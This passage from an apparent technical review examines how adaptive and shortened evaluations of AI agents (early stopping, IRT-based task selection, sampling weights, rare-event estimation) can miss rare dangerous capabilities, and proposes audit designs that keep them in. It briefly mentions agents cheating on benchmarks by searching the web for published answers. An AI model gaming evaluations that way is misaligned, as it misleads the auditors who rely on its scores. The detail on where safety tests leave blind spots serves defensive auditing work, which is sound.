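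The correction would also have less variance to remove in most agent evaluations. In the GPT-5 example, variation between trials made up a third of the total variance, so removing all of it would reduce the tasks needed in a large random sample by at most a third, a factor of 1.5. To remove even part of it, an evaluator would need to know the probability of each action the agent might have taken and estimate how the run would have ended after each one. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) points out that *AIVAT*'s advantage grows with the number of players whose strategies are known, but a website or a simulated customer is more like an opponent with an unknown strategy.

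The evaluator does know the probabilities for one important chance event, the random draw of tasks. The AIPW correction already adjusts for an easy or hard draw. But reducing the variance 54-fold would require predictions that correlate at about 0.99 with the actual results, and predictions of whether an agent will pass a single task are far less accurate than that.

### Stopping a run before it ends

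*EarlyEval* saves money by stopping individual runs early when it can predict their outcome. In one coding run of 45 steps, the agent made the correct change at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it. The method trains two sets of decision trees on other agents' recorded runs, one to predict passes and the other to predict failures. After every step, both sets use the agent's actions, the text of its commands and error messages and, if available, how closely its work matches the reference solution to update their predictions. If the confidence of either prediction exceeds a chosen level, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted result.

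The researchers trained and tested the method on more than 21,000 runs. They held out one agent at a time and trained on the others. On Terminal-Bench, they also removed all training runs that used the held-out agent's model or, in a separate test, its scaffold. The table shows the settings they recommend.

| Benchmark | New to the method | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in score |
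|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Model | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Model | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Scaffold | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | Model | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

Token savings are larger than step savings because the late steps of a run use the most tokens, since the model has to process everything that came before. The method can be combined with a shorter test. Running half the tasks and saving 30% of the cost of each would reduce the total cost to 35% of the original, but the score would then be affected by the errors of both methods.

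Failures were easier to predict than passes. On Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, nearly a third of the runs that the method stopped as passes would have failed. On Toolathlon, the recommended setting never predicted a pass. Of the runs it stopped as failures, 3.4% would have succeeded, or about one lost success per hundred runs overall. That barely changes an average score, but it could hide a rare success that an auditor is looking for.

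Early stopping can lower a strong agent's score by more than the average suggests. On Terminal-Bench with a new model, it lowered scores by 2.0 points on average, but by 4.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold. One possible reason is that the decision trees learned from weaker agents, which rarely recover after a bad start. *EarlyEval* recommends early stopping for repeated tests during development and full runs for official scores. The method also needs recorded runs on the same benchmark, so an auditor can't use it on newly written tasks until other agents have attempted them.

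## Why adaptive tests skip rare and dangerous tasks

A task that an agent will almost certainly fail provides very little information about the agent's ability, so an adaptive test leaves it until last, and a short test ends before reaching it. The method saves money by skipping such tasks, but they include the ones where a pass would matter most to an auditor, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

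### Why the hardest tasks come last

Under the Rasch model, a task that an agent has probability p of passing provides p(1 − p) of information. A task the agent has a 1% chance of passing provides 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times less than the 0.25 from an evenly matched task. Its difficulty is 4.6 logits above the agent's ability. An adaptive test that always picks the most informative task left will therefore run it only after every task within 4.6 logits of the agent's ability in either direction, which may be nearly the whole pool.

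Passing a task far above the agent's estimated level would raise its ability estimate about twice as much as passing an evenly matched one, but a pass is so unlikely that it adds little to the task's expected information. The formula for expected information also doesn't include how much harm an agent could do if it can complete the task.

The p-IRT formula then fills in the predicted 1% for the missing result. Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks includes three tail-risk tasks, and the agent could pass all of them. The formula counts 0.03 passes instead of 3, so the estimated score is 0.6 points too low. Short tests of agents often have average errors of one to four points, so this error wouldn't look unusual even to an auditor who later learned the true full score. Checking the agent's results for odd patterns wouldn't reveal it either, because such checks use only the tasks the agent attempted.

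A 1% chance of passing a task can arise in two ways. One agent in a hundred may pass every time, so a single run would reveal the ability, but the adaptive test skips that run. Or the agent may succeed in one attempt out of a hundred, so an auditor would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Such rare events can still matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that even when a seemingly safe model rarely produces harmful outputs, they can still occur at the scale of deployment.

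### Specialized tasks that say little about general ability

The test can also skip a task of moderate difficulty if the task barely separates strong agents from weak ones. Under the two-parameter model, a task provides a²p(1 − p) information, where a is its discrimination and p is the agent's chance of success. A task with a discrimination of 0.2 and a 50% chance of success therefore provides 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, about as little as a task with a discrimination of 1 and a 1% chance.

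Low discrimination can be a sign of a broken task, but sound tasks can have it too. Suppose a task requires knowledge of one type of industrial control system, and agents pass it if their training data happened to cover that system. Weak agents then pass about as often as strong ones. Calibration gives the task a discrimination near zero, so the selection rule treats it like a task with a faulty answer key. If half of the earlier agents passed, a new agent's predicted chance of passing is about 50%, however it did on the other tasks. That prediction doesn't help an auditor determine whether this agent can do the task.

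Safety training can further weaken the link between general ability and passing dangerous tasks. If a strong agent refuses a dangerous task and a weak one tries and fails, passes no longer rise with ability. A statistical model that measures several abilities can represent such patterns when enough earlier agents show them, but a skill that only one or two agents have barely affects the response matrix.

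### What a random sample would catch

Random sampling also misses most tail-risk tasks. If an auditor cares about three particular tasks out of 500, a random sample of 50 misses all three with a probability of

(450 × 449 × 448) / (500 × 499 × 498) = 0.73

The sample needs 316 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three, and 492 for the same chance of including all of them.

But a random sample gives every task a known chance of selection, here 10%. If ten agents each take a separate sample, each task has a 65% chance of being run at least once. An adaptive test that skips a task for one agent will usually skip it for other agents of similar ability, so testing more of them probably won't get that task run.

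### What short safety tests leave out

The clearest evidence comes from safety benchmarks for language models, where a "pass" usually means a safe response. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated a two-parameter model on each of six benchmarks, holding out ten language models each time. They then looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of those ten had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The table compares this test with a random sample of the same length.

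| Benchmark | Questions | Length of adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

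On SafetyBench, a random sample reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, but the adaptive test never did. One possible reason is that only 19 models were left for calibration, too few to estimate the discriminations of more than 11,000 questions.

AIR-Bench shows this most clearly. It covers 314 categories of risk, and the adaptive test asked each model only six questions, so at least 308 categories went untested for every model. A random sample needed about 50 questions to rank the models as accurately, and it would still leave at least 264 categories untested. The adaptive ranking is accurate despite these gaps because most categories put the models in much the same order. A category has about 18 questions on average, so a model that is dangerous in only one category would lose about 0.3 points on the full benchmark and barely move in the ranking.

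Spagliardi and colleagues say most AIR-Bench questions lie on a "low-information floor" and call them redundant. These questions are redundant for ranking the models in their study. *Are We Testing Too Much?* points out that redundancy depends on which models were evaluated and which result the evaluator wants to preserve. An auditor who needs to know whether a model is safe in each category could drop very few of the questions.

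On a safety benchmark, the danger is an unexpected failure on an easy question. If a model has a 99% chance of responding safely to a question, the question's information is again 0.0099. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, so most questions provided little information about most models. An adaptive test skips these questions, so it would miss the one model that responds unsafely where all the others are safe.

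Researchers remove some of these questions before testing starts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* began with 5,255 questions and kept 5,067 after removing those without valid answers and those on which all models had the same result. In a summary, the same researchers call a question that every model passes or fails "useless". Such a question doesn't help compare the models already tested, but an auditor would want to know if a new model were the first to fail it. For their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues removed questions whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less. With 29 to 82 models, this removes only questions on which all models agree, but with 1,000 models it would also remove questions on which up to ten models differed from the rest.

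### Three safety abilities instead of one

The three abilities in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* come from a factor analysis of the 134 models, out of 192, that had complete enough results. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness is the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models that scored high on this also refused more harmless requests that merely looked harmful.
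- Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm combined one benchmark of harmful requests with one on health questions. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The exact number is uncertain, since one of the statistical criteria favored two factors, but all the main criteria rejected a single one.

A test that assumes one ability can therefore neglect the others. When 25 questions all measured truthfulness, they ranked models on the TruthfulQA benchmark with a correlation of 0.73, but the correlation fell to 0.60 when the same number of questions was spread over all eight benchmarks. The direction of each score also matters, because averaging the eight benchmarks lets the score for answering harmless requests partly cancel the scores for refusing harmful ones. Reversing the score for harmless requests raised the rank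 correlation of a random 25-question sample from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing questions achieved.

The researchers built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three abilities. These tests had 24% less error than random samples of the same length for refusal strictness, 15% less for truthfulness and only 3% less for contextual harm.

Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random sampling when they were very short. On three of the benchmarks, a test of about ten adaptively chosen questions had 18% to 34% less error than one of ten random questions. By 50 questions, random sampling was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. For the combined score, with the reversed benchmark corrected, the adaptive test had 22% less error at 25 questions, and a random sample needed about 55 questions to match it. An auditor who can run 50 or 100 questions would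 therefore lose little accuracy by sampling at random, and would get broader coverage.

Both studies tested single responses, not agents. An agent may refuse an openly harmful request and still do something harmful partway through a long task. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also cautions that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

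*SecProbe* (2026) applies adaptive testing to coding agents on cybersecurity tasks. It also writes new tasks for ability levels that the existing ones measure poorly, which helps when a benchmark has too few hard tasks. It reached its target precision with 244 tasks, compared with 328 when new tasks were written at random. But that target is still only about how precisely the test measures ability, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the tasks cover every kind of attack an auditor worries about.

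### Hard tasks are poor for ranking agents

Ndzomga compared several ways of choosing the same number of tasks from agent benchmarks. Tasks in the 30–70% range had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.89 for the easiest tasks, 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest. Predicting full scores from the hardest tasks was also far less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent. Sampling evenly across difficulty levels did worse than the 30–70% rule too. Ndzomga concludes that the hardest tasks contribute "noise rather than signal" and that leaving them out matters more than which other tasks remain.

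For a leaderboard, this is good advice. A task that nearly all agents fail can't separate them, and most of these benchmarks ran each task only once, so a lone pass may be luck. It may also be cheating, as with the agents that searched the web for published answers. But for an auditor looking for dangerous abilities, a lone pass is a reason to read the record of the run and repeat the task, because a genuine pass may be the most important result of the evaluation.

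Selecting tasks that separate agents well can also concentrate a test on one type of risk. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) tested how agents handle stored information over long interactions. They wrote 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks, such as revealing one user's data to another or forgetting a safety instruction. In one experiment, they used the results of four models to choose 24 episodes. The selection ranked those four models perfectly, but 20 of the 24 episodes were about resolving conflicting facts, and each of the other four risks had only one.

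Such a selection could hide many failures on the leakage episodes. The smallest model averaged 78% on the full benchmark but passed only 1 of the 24 episodes on leaks between users, although some failures may have been harmless refusals. Jiang and colleagues criticize the 30–70% rule for ignoring whether serious failures remain in the test. Their study used only five small models, so its rankings are weak evidence, but the lopsided selection shows that a subset can rank models perfectly while barely testing most of the risks.

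### When skipping hard tasks does little harm

Skipping hard tasks would do little harm if a single ability determined agents' results. An agent that passes 20% of tasks of difficulty 0 has an ability of −1.4. It would have about a 0.25% chance of passing a task of difficulty 4.6, and about a 0.7% chance of passing at least one of three such tasks. An auditor would learn little from running them and could spend the money better elsewhere.

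An adaptive test skips different tasks for different agents. An agent with an ability of 3 passes 95% of the tasks of difficulty 0, and each of those provides only 0.045 of information. The same agent has a 17% chance of passing the task of difficulty 4.6, which provides 0.14 of information, about three times as much, so the test will select the hard task. This makes it safer than a fixed subset of medium tasks, which never tests a strong agent on hard ones. It also reaches the hard tasks sooner than a random sample would.

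There is good evidence that one general ability explains much of how AI models perform. Ge and colleagues fitted a single ability to the results on four coding benchmarks, and it separated passes from failures well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that one factor explained 79% across 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, including some that test agents.

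These studies provide less evidence about rare tasks. The last two used average scores, which hide unusual results on individual tasks. Even in the average scores, one number did not capture everything. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the others. With the linear methods that predicted best, three factors were more accurate than one, although the standard tests had found only one factor. With another family of methods, one factor was more accurate. Ge and colleagues' results are for individual tasks, but their accuracy measure covers all passes and failures, and passes on the hardest tasks are a tiny share of these.

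Correlations between individual tasks also don't settle whether a benchmark measures a single ability, because results on single tasks are noisy. Under the Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, two tasks of average difficulty have a correlation of only about 0.17 if agents' abilities have a standard deviation of one logit. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between two tasks in the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, and most of the benchmarks are compatible with one ability. The 0.03 for Online Mind2Web is harder to explain that way, unless the agents were all about equally strong or most tasks were very easy or very hard.

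Some tasks are also difficult for reasons mostly unrelated to how demanding they look. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identified 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that require only small code changes and that human annotators had rated as easy, but that none of the 19 agents solved. A test would predict that a new agent passes these tasks if its difficulty ratings came from human judgment, but fails them if the ratings came from agents' results. If the 19 agents failed because of a specific weakness they share, a new agent without it might pass all 12 tasks without being stronger in general.

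A model's results on other tasks may be especially poor predictors of its results on dangerous ones, since dangerous tasks often require specialized knowledge and developers train models to refuse them. A model can be unusually strong at one kind of task, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6 on optimization tasks.

### How to check whether one ability is enough

An auditor can test the assumption on past agents that attempted every task. The auditor calibrates the tasks on some of these agents and estimates the abilities of the others from a short adaptive test. The auditor then finds every skipped task that one of these other agents had a very low predicted probability of passing, and counts how many the agents actually passed. Suppose there are 2,000 such cases with an average predicted probability of 1%. If the model is right, there should be about 20 passes, and chance alone would rarely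 produce fewer than 11 or more than 29. If there are 60, the test is skipping tasks that agents can do.

The auditor has to use agents that were not part of the calibration. Otherwise the estimated difficulties already match how many agents passed each task, and the total number of passes will look right even if the wrong agents passed. The auditor should also count passes separately for each type of dangerous task, because a good result on coding tasks could hide a bad one on biology. Rerunning the tasks that agents unexpectedly passed would show which passes were luck.

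This check needs a lot of data. If no agent passes in 300 independent cases, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true pass rate is below about 1%. Testing a hundred agents on three tail-risk tasks would provide 300 cases, but agents built on related models are not independent, so the upper bound on the pass rate would be higher. For the rarest tasks, the check can't be done at all. If every past agent has failed a task, the results show that the task is hard, but they don't show whether the first agent to pass it will also be strong at everything else.

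## Test designs that keep rare and dangerous tasks in

An auditor can keep rare and dangerous tasks in a short test by making them compulsory, by setting quotas for each kind of risk, or by giving every task a known chance of selection. These designs determine which tasks the agent attempts, but a few failed attempts are still weak evidence that it can't do something. Statistical methods for rare events are meant to get more information from each run. Researchers have tested most of these methods on language models answering a prompt, and hardly at all on agents.

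### A compulsory set

The simplest design has every agent run all the high-stakes tasks and uses an adaptive test to choose among the rest. Experts have to pick the compulsory tasks by how much harm an agent could do if it passed them, because a response matrix doesn't contain this information. *Are We Testing Too Much?* similarly recommends directly testing tasks that a compression method can't support.

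This design never substitutes a prediction for a result on a listed task. The added cost depends mostly on the number of trials per listed task. Suppose an adaptive test runs 100 of 500 tasks, and the auditor adds 20 compulsory ones. If each compulsory task gets one trial, the test saves 76% of the runs instead of 80%. With five trials each, it saves 60%. The dollar savings probably fall further, since agents tend to spend more on tasks they fail.

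The auditor should report the result of each compulsory task separately, because a few passes would barely change the overall score. If these tasks require unusual knowledge, it is also safer to leave them out of the ability estimate.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks resembled a compulsory set without an adaptive part. None of the agent studies discussed so far combined a compulsory set with adaptive testing. A compulsory set covers only the dangers somebody thought of in advance.

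### Content quotas and shadow tests

Adaptive tests for people have a similar problem. A mathematics exam that always selects the most informative question might include only algebra questions. In 1989, the psychometricians Gage Kingsbury and Anthony Zara proposed a quota rule. After each answer, the test selects the most informative question from the content area furthest below its target share.

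For a safety test, the areas could be categories of risk. A test with one question from each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories would use only 5.5% of the benchmark, but it would be much longer than the six questions that were enough to rank the models.

An auditor who uses a selection rule that plans only one task ahead can run out of money before meeting the test's quotas. Suppose the auditor has $20 and wants at least one network-attack task, which costs $12. Coding tasks cost $4 each and are more informative. If the test starts with three coding tasks, the auditor has $8 left and can't afford the network-attack task.

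Wim van der Linden and Lynda Reese published a solution in 1998, called the shadow test. Before each question, a computer plans the whole test:

1. Assemble a complete test that includes every question already asked, meets all the quotas and has the most information at the current ability estimate.
2. Ask the most informative new question from this plan.
3. Estimate the ability again, return the unused questions to the pool and make a new plan.

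In the example, the first plan contains two coding tasks and the network task, so the money for the network task stays in reserve. As long as some test can meet all the quotas, the finished test will meet them. A standard optimization program can make the plan in much less time than an agent run takes.

The planned test estimates ability less precisely than five coding tasks would. If each coding task provides 0.25 of information and the network task 0.02, the planned test provides 0.52 and the five coding tasks 1.25, so the standard error is 1.39 logits instead of 0.89. In a longer test, a few tasks like the network task would reduce precision much less.

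Quotas guarantee a number of tasks per category, but they don't guarantee that the dangerous ones are included. Within a category, the test still picks the most informative task, so it can meet a quota for network attacks with a task of medium difficulty. The auditor can set separate quotas for hard tasks or draw tasks at random within each category.

Results for a single category are also imprecise when they rest on a few runs. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, pull each category's estimate toward a value predicted from all categories. The category's own result gets a weight of

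γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance between categories and d is the variance of the category's own estimate. Suppose categories vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one category has a standard error of 20 points. The weight is then 100/500, or 0.2. If the agent passed 60% of the tasks in that category and the prediction is 10%, the smoothed estimate is 20%. Smoothing made the estimates more accurate overall in their data, but it can make an unusually dangerous category look ordinary. An auditor should publish the unsmoothed result as well.

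None of the agent studies discussed so far used shadow tests or quotas by type of risk. The difficulty-based subsets that She and Lin built for Meta's agent are loosely similar to such quotas, but they guarantee coverage of easy and hard questions, not of particular dangers.

### A known chance for every task

An auditor can also let chance decide which tasks to run, with higher chances for more informative tasks, as long as every task has a known chance above zero. The raw pass rate is then biased toward the tasks with high chances. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, from survey statistics, removes this bias by dividing each result by the task's chance of selection. If πᵢ is that chance and uᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the estimated score on N tasks is

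score = (1/N) × Σ uᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers only the tasks that the agent ran. A pass on a task with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar passes that the sample probably missed. The estimate is correct on average over repeated samples, even if the task difficulties are wrong.

Kawano and colleagues sampled from conversations that users had rated, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear as others. Without the weights, the average stayed biased however large the sample was. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should.

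The weights add variance, especially when the agent passes a task that the test rarely selects. In the earlier example, an agent can pass three tail-risk tasks out of 500, which should add 0.6 points to its score. The table shows what happens if the test selects each of those three tasks independently with the same chance.

| Chance of selection | Weight | Points added by one observed pass | Chance that none of the three runs | Standard deviation added to the score |
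|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 10 | 94% | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 73% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4 | 13% | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |

The three tasks add 0.6 points on average in every row. With a 2% chance of being selected, however, they usually add nothing, and occasionally a single pass adds ten points. The last row shows a compulsory set.

Predictions from past results, as in the AIPW correction, reduce this variance for ordinary tasks but help little here. If an agent passes a task with a predicted chance of 1%, the result differs from the prediction by 0.99, and the correction multiplies that difference by the weight.

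An adaptive test can give every task a known chance of being selected by occasionally choosing at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tried this when comparing language models. In 90% of cases, the method chose a pair that could help settle which model was best, and otherwise a random pair. This raised its success rate at identifying the best model from 38% to 52%. As the share of random choices fell, only the estimates with inverse-probability weights kept valid confidence intervals.

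The same mixture would protect an agent's estimated score from bias, but it wouldn't ensure that the test includes the dangerous tasks. A 50-run test that makes 10% of its choices at random makes about five random draws, so a particular task in a pool of 500 has about a 1% chance of being picked this way. Neither study tested the weights on long tasks with tools. The weights are most useful for estimating scores, and the auditor should still make the most dangerous tasks compulsory.

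### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing a task, and the auditor runs it n times. The chance that every run fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate from about 30 runs. After one failure, the exact bound is 95%, so a single failed run rules out very little. Five straight failures lower the bound to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%.

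The table shows how many consecutive failures are needed to rule out higher pass rates, and what the runs cost at three of the prices reported earlier. The lowest price is the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the middle one is for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, and the highest is for Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

| Pass rate to exclude | Runs, all failed | At $1.84 per run | At $7.39 per run | At $32 per run |
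|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $53 | $214 | $928 |
| 5% | 59 | $109 | $436 | $1,888 |
| 1% | 299 | $550 | $2,210 | $9,568 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,511 | $22,133 | $95,840 |

These are model fees for a single task. Ruling out a 1% pass rate on each of 20 tail-risk tasks would take 5,980 runs, twelve times as many as running a 500-task benchmark once. At $7.39 per run, that would cost about $44,000. For one research task with a budget of $10,000 per run, 299 runs would cost about $3 million.

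Choosing tasks more cleverly can't lower these numbers, because the calculation uses only runs of the task in question. Results on other tasks can replace some of those runs only if the auditor trusts a statistical model that connects the other tasks to this one.

Spreading 300 runs over 30 tasks, ten runs each, supports a weaker claim. If the agent fails every run, its average pass rate across the tasks is probably below 1%, but it could still pass one particular task 26% of the time.

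An auditor needs all 299 runs only if the agent never passes, because testing can stop at the first genuine pass. An agent that passes one time in ten needs ten runs on average to do so. Finding a moderately reliable ability therefore takes far fewer runs than ruling out a rare one. The auditor should also confirm that the task is solvable and the tools work, since failures caused by a broken server are not evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

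### Dividing a dangerous task into milestones

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often divide a long task into milestones, such as finding a vulnerability and then gaining control of a server. For each milestone, they set up the state the agent would be in before it and run the agent from there a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what evaluators can conclude if every run fails.

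In their example, the agent fails ten runs at each of four milestones. The highest chance of passing all four that is consistent with these failures occurs when the agent is equally likely to pass each one. In that case, its chance at each milestone is at most about 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, so its chance of passing all four in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Establishing the same limit by running the whole task would take more than 60,000 failed runs instead of 40.

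Real attackers can try repeatedly, so the risk depends on how much progress each failure erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures show that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. Keeping that limit for twice as many attempts requires about 19% more test runs in the first case and twice as many in the second.

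These savings depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. The test can't check this assumption. Suppose the agent adopts an approach that works at every milestone in one campaign out of twenty. Its chance of completing the task is then 5%, although multiplying its chances at the four milestones gives 0.0006%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues designed the calculation for agents and reanalyzed a published record of failed runs. The result is most convincing for tasks whose stages require different skills and have no alternative routes.

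### Concentrating runs where failures occur

Other methods reduce the number of runs by making rare events more common during the test and then correcting for this. In importance sampling, an evaluator draws inputs or outputs from an altered distribution Q instead of the normal distribution P, and multiplies each result by P/Q. If a rare event is 100 times more likely under Q, each occurrence counts as one hundredth.

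In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this to mathematics problems that language models almost always solve. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by changing names and numbers. A model failed a version if most of its sampled answers were wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated. On one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with random versions of a template, finds the values that appear in failures and makes them more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it estimates the failure rate with importance weights. Some samples always come from the original distribution, so no weight becomes too large.

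In the best case, the method took 156 times fewer samples than random testing for the same precision. This was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same template, the method had almost no advantage with a majority vote over four answers. Many of the other gains were between twofold and fivefold. The method worked best when failures were rare and consistently involved the same few values.

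Kim and colleagues did not test agents. To apply their method to agents, an auditor would need a dangerous task with many adjustable details, and the rare event would usually be a pass. Even the smallest setting in the study used 5,000 samples, which would cost $9,200 at $1.84 per agent run. The method also requires some observed events before it can learn where they occur. For models that never failed a template, Kim and colleagues could report only an ordinary upper bound, like the one for a clean record.

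Active testing also uses earlier results to decide where to sample. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups test questions by a language model's internal states, then samples more from groups with varied results. It is designed to estimate average performance, not to find rare failures. A group whose results have all been the same so far tends to get fewer samples, which is a disadvantage for tail-risk tasks, where a long series of failures may precede a pass. Huang and colleagues tested the method on five language models and seven datasets, not on agents.

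### Estimating rare outputs

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change with importance weights. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

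Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered model specifically to produce the rare event. For one type of event with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even counting the training. They were motivated by agent safety but tested only text from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.

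Long agent runs would make such corrections unstable. The weight for a whole output is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the ratio were 1.001 at every token, the weight would be about 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. A few runs could then dominate the estimate. These methods also require access to the model's weights or internal states, which outside auditors rarely have.

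Splitting methods don't need an altered model. Suppose an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has four stages, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. An evaluator can copy the partial outputs that reach each stage and continue from there, so a few hundred partial runs may be enough to estimate the probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), describes a related method that uses the model's internal states to identify promising partial outputs and shifts the sampling budget toward them. Both papers worked with language models, but splitting seems easier to adapt to agents than importance sampling. The evaluator would still have to copy the agent's whole environment at each stage and measure the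 agent's progress reliably.

### Forecasting from near misses

If none of the test inputs produces a harmful response, some may still have come closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict the worst case in a much larger set of inputs. For each input, they measured the probability p of a harmful response and converted it to the score

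ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the worst input in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%, that factor is two thirds, and the forecast is 4.6% for the worst input in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

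Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 requests about dangerous substances, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts can distinguish a negligible risk from a substantial one, but they are too imprecise to judge whether a risk crosses a set threshold. The study's tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions instead of agent runs.

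Later work found cases where such forecasts fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. Such forecasts can also fail when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In one of the paper's experiments, 0.32% of prompts were dangerous, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. The scores on ordinary prompts were then little help in predicting the scores on dangerous ones.

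One way to reduce the forecast error is to train the model so that its worst failures match the forecast more closely. In a simple grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into traps, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Among the studies here, this is the only test of these forecasts on an agent, and the agent was a small neural network without a language model or tools.

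*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes another kind of extrapolation, tested on the language model Qwen 3 4B. The method mixes the model with a second one and extrapolates from the mixtures to estimate how often the original shows a rare behavior. A commenter objected that this can go wrong if the two models produce different forms of the behavior. For example, if the second model favors one insult and the original favors another, the mixtures are a poor guide to how often the original is insulting.

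Forecasting is also harder for agents because most tasks are scored only as a pass or a failure. To score near misses, an auditor has to give partial credit for progress or estimate each task's pass rate from many runs. Partial credit takes fewer runs, but an agent that regularly completes half of a dangerous task isn't necessarily close to completing the rest.

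## What an auditor saves and what the saving depends on

A short test costs less to run on each agent, but somebody first has to run other agents on the full benchmark to find out how difficult the tasks are. Whether an auditor saves money overall depends on who pays for these calibration runs and how many agents take the short test afterwards.

### How many agents repay the calibration

Ndzomga's prices allow a rough estimate of the saving on six benchmarks: GAIA, the short SWE-bench Verified, USACO, TAU-bench Airline, CoreBench Hard and Online Mind2Web. At median prices, running one agent on all six costs $723. Keeping only the tasks of medium difficulty saves $447, or 62%. If the auditor alone pays for ten calibration runs, they cost $7,230, which the auditor recovers after testing 17 more agents. Fifteen runs make the selection more stable, but they cost $10,845, which takes 25 agents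 to recover.

If calibration runs and later runs cost the same per agent, the price level cancels out:

agents needed = calibration runs / share of the cost saved

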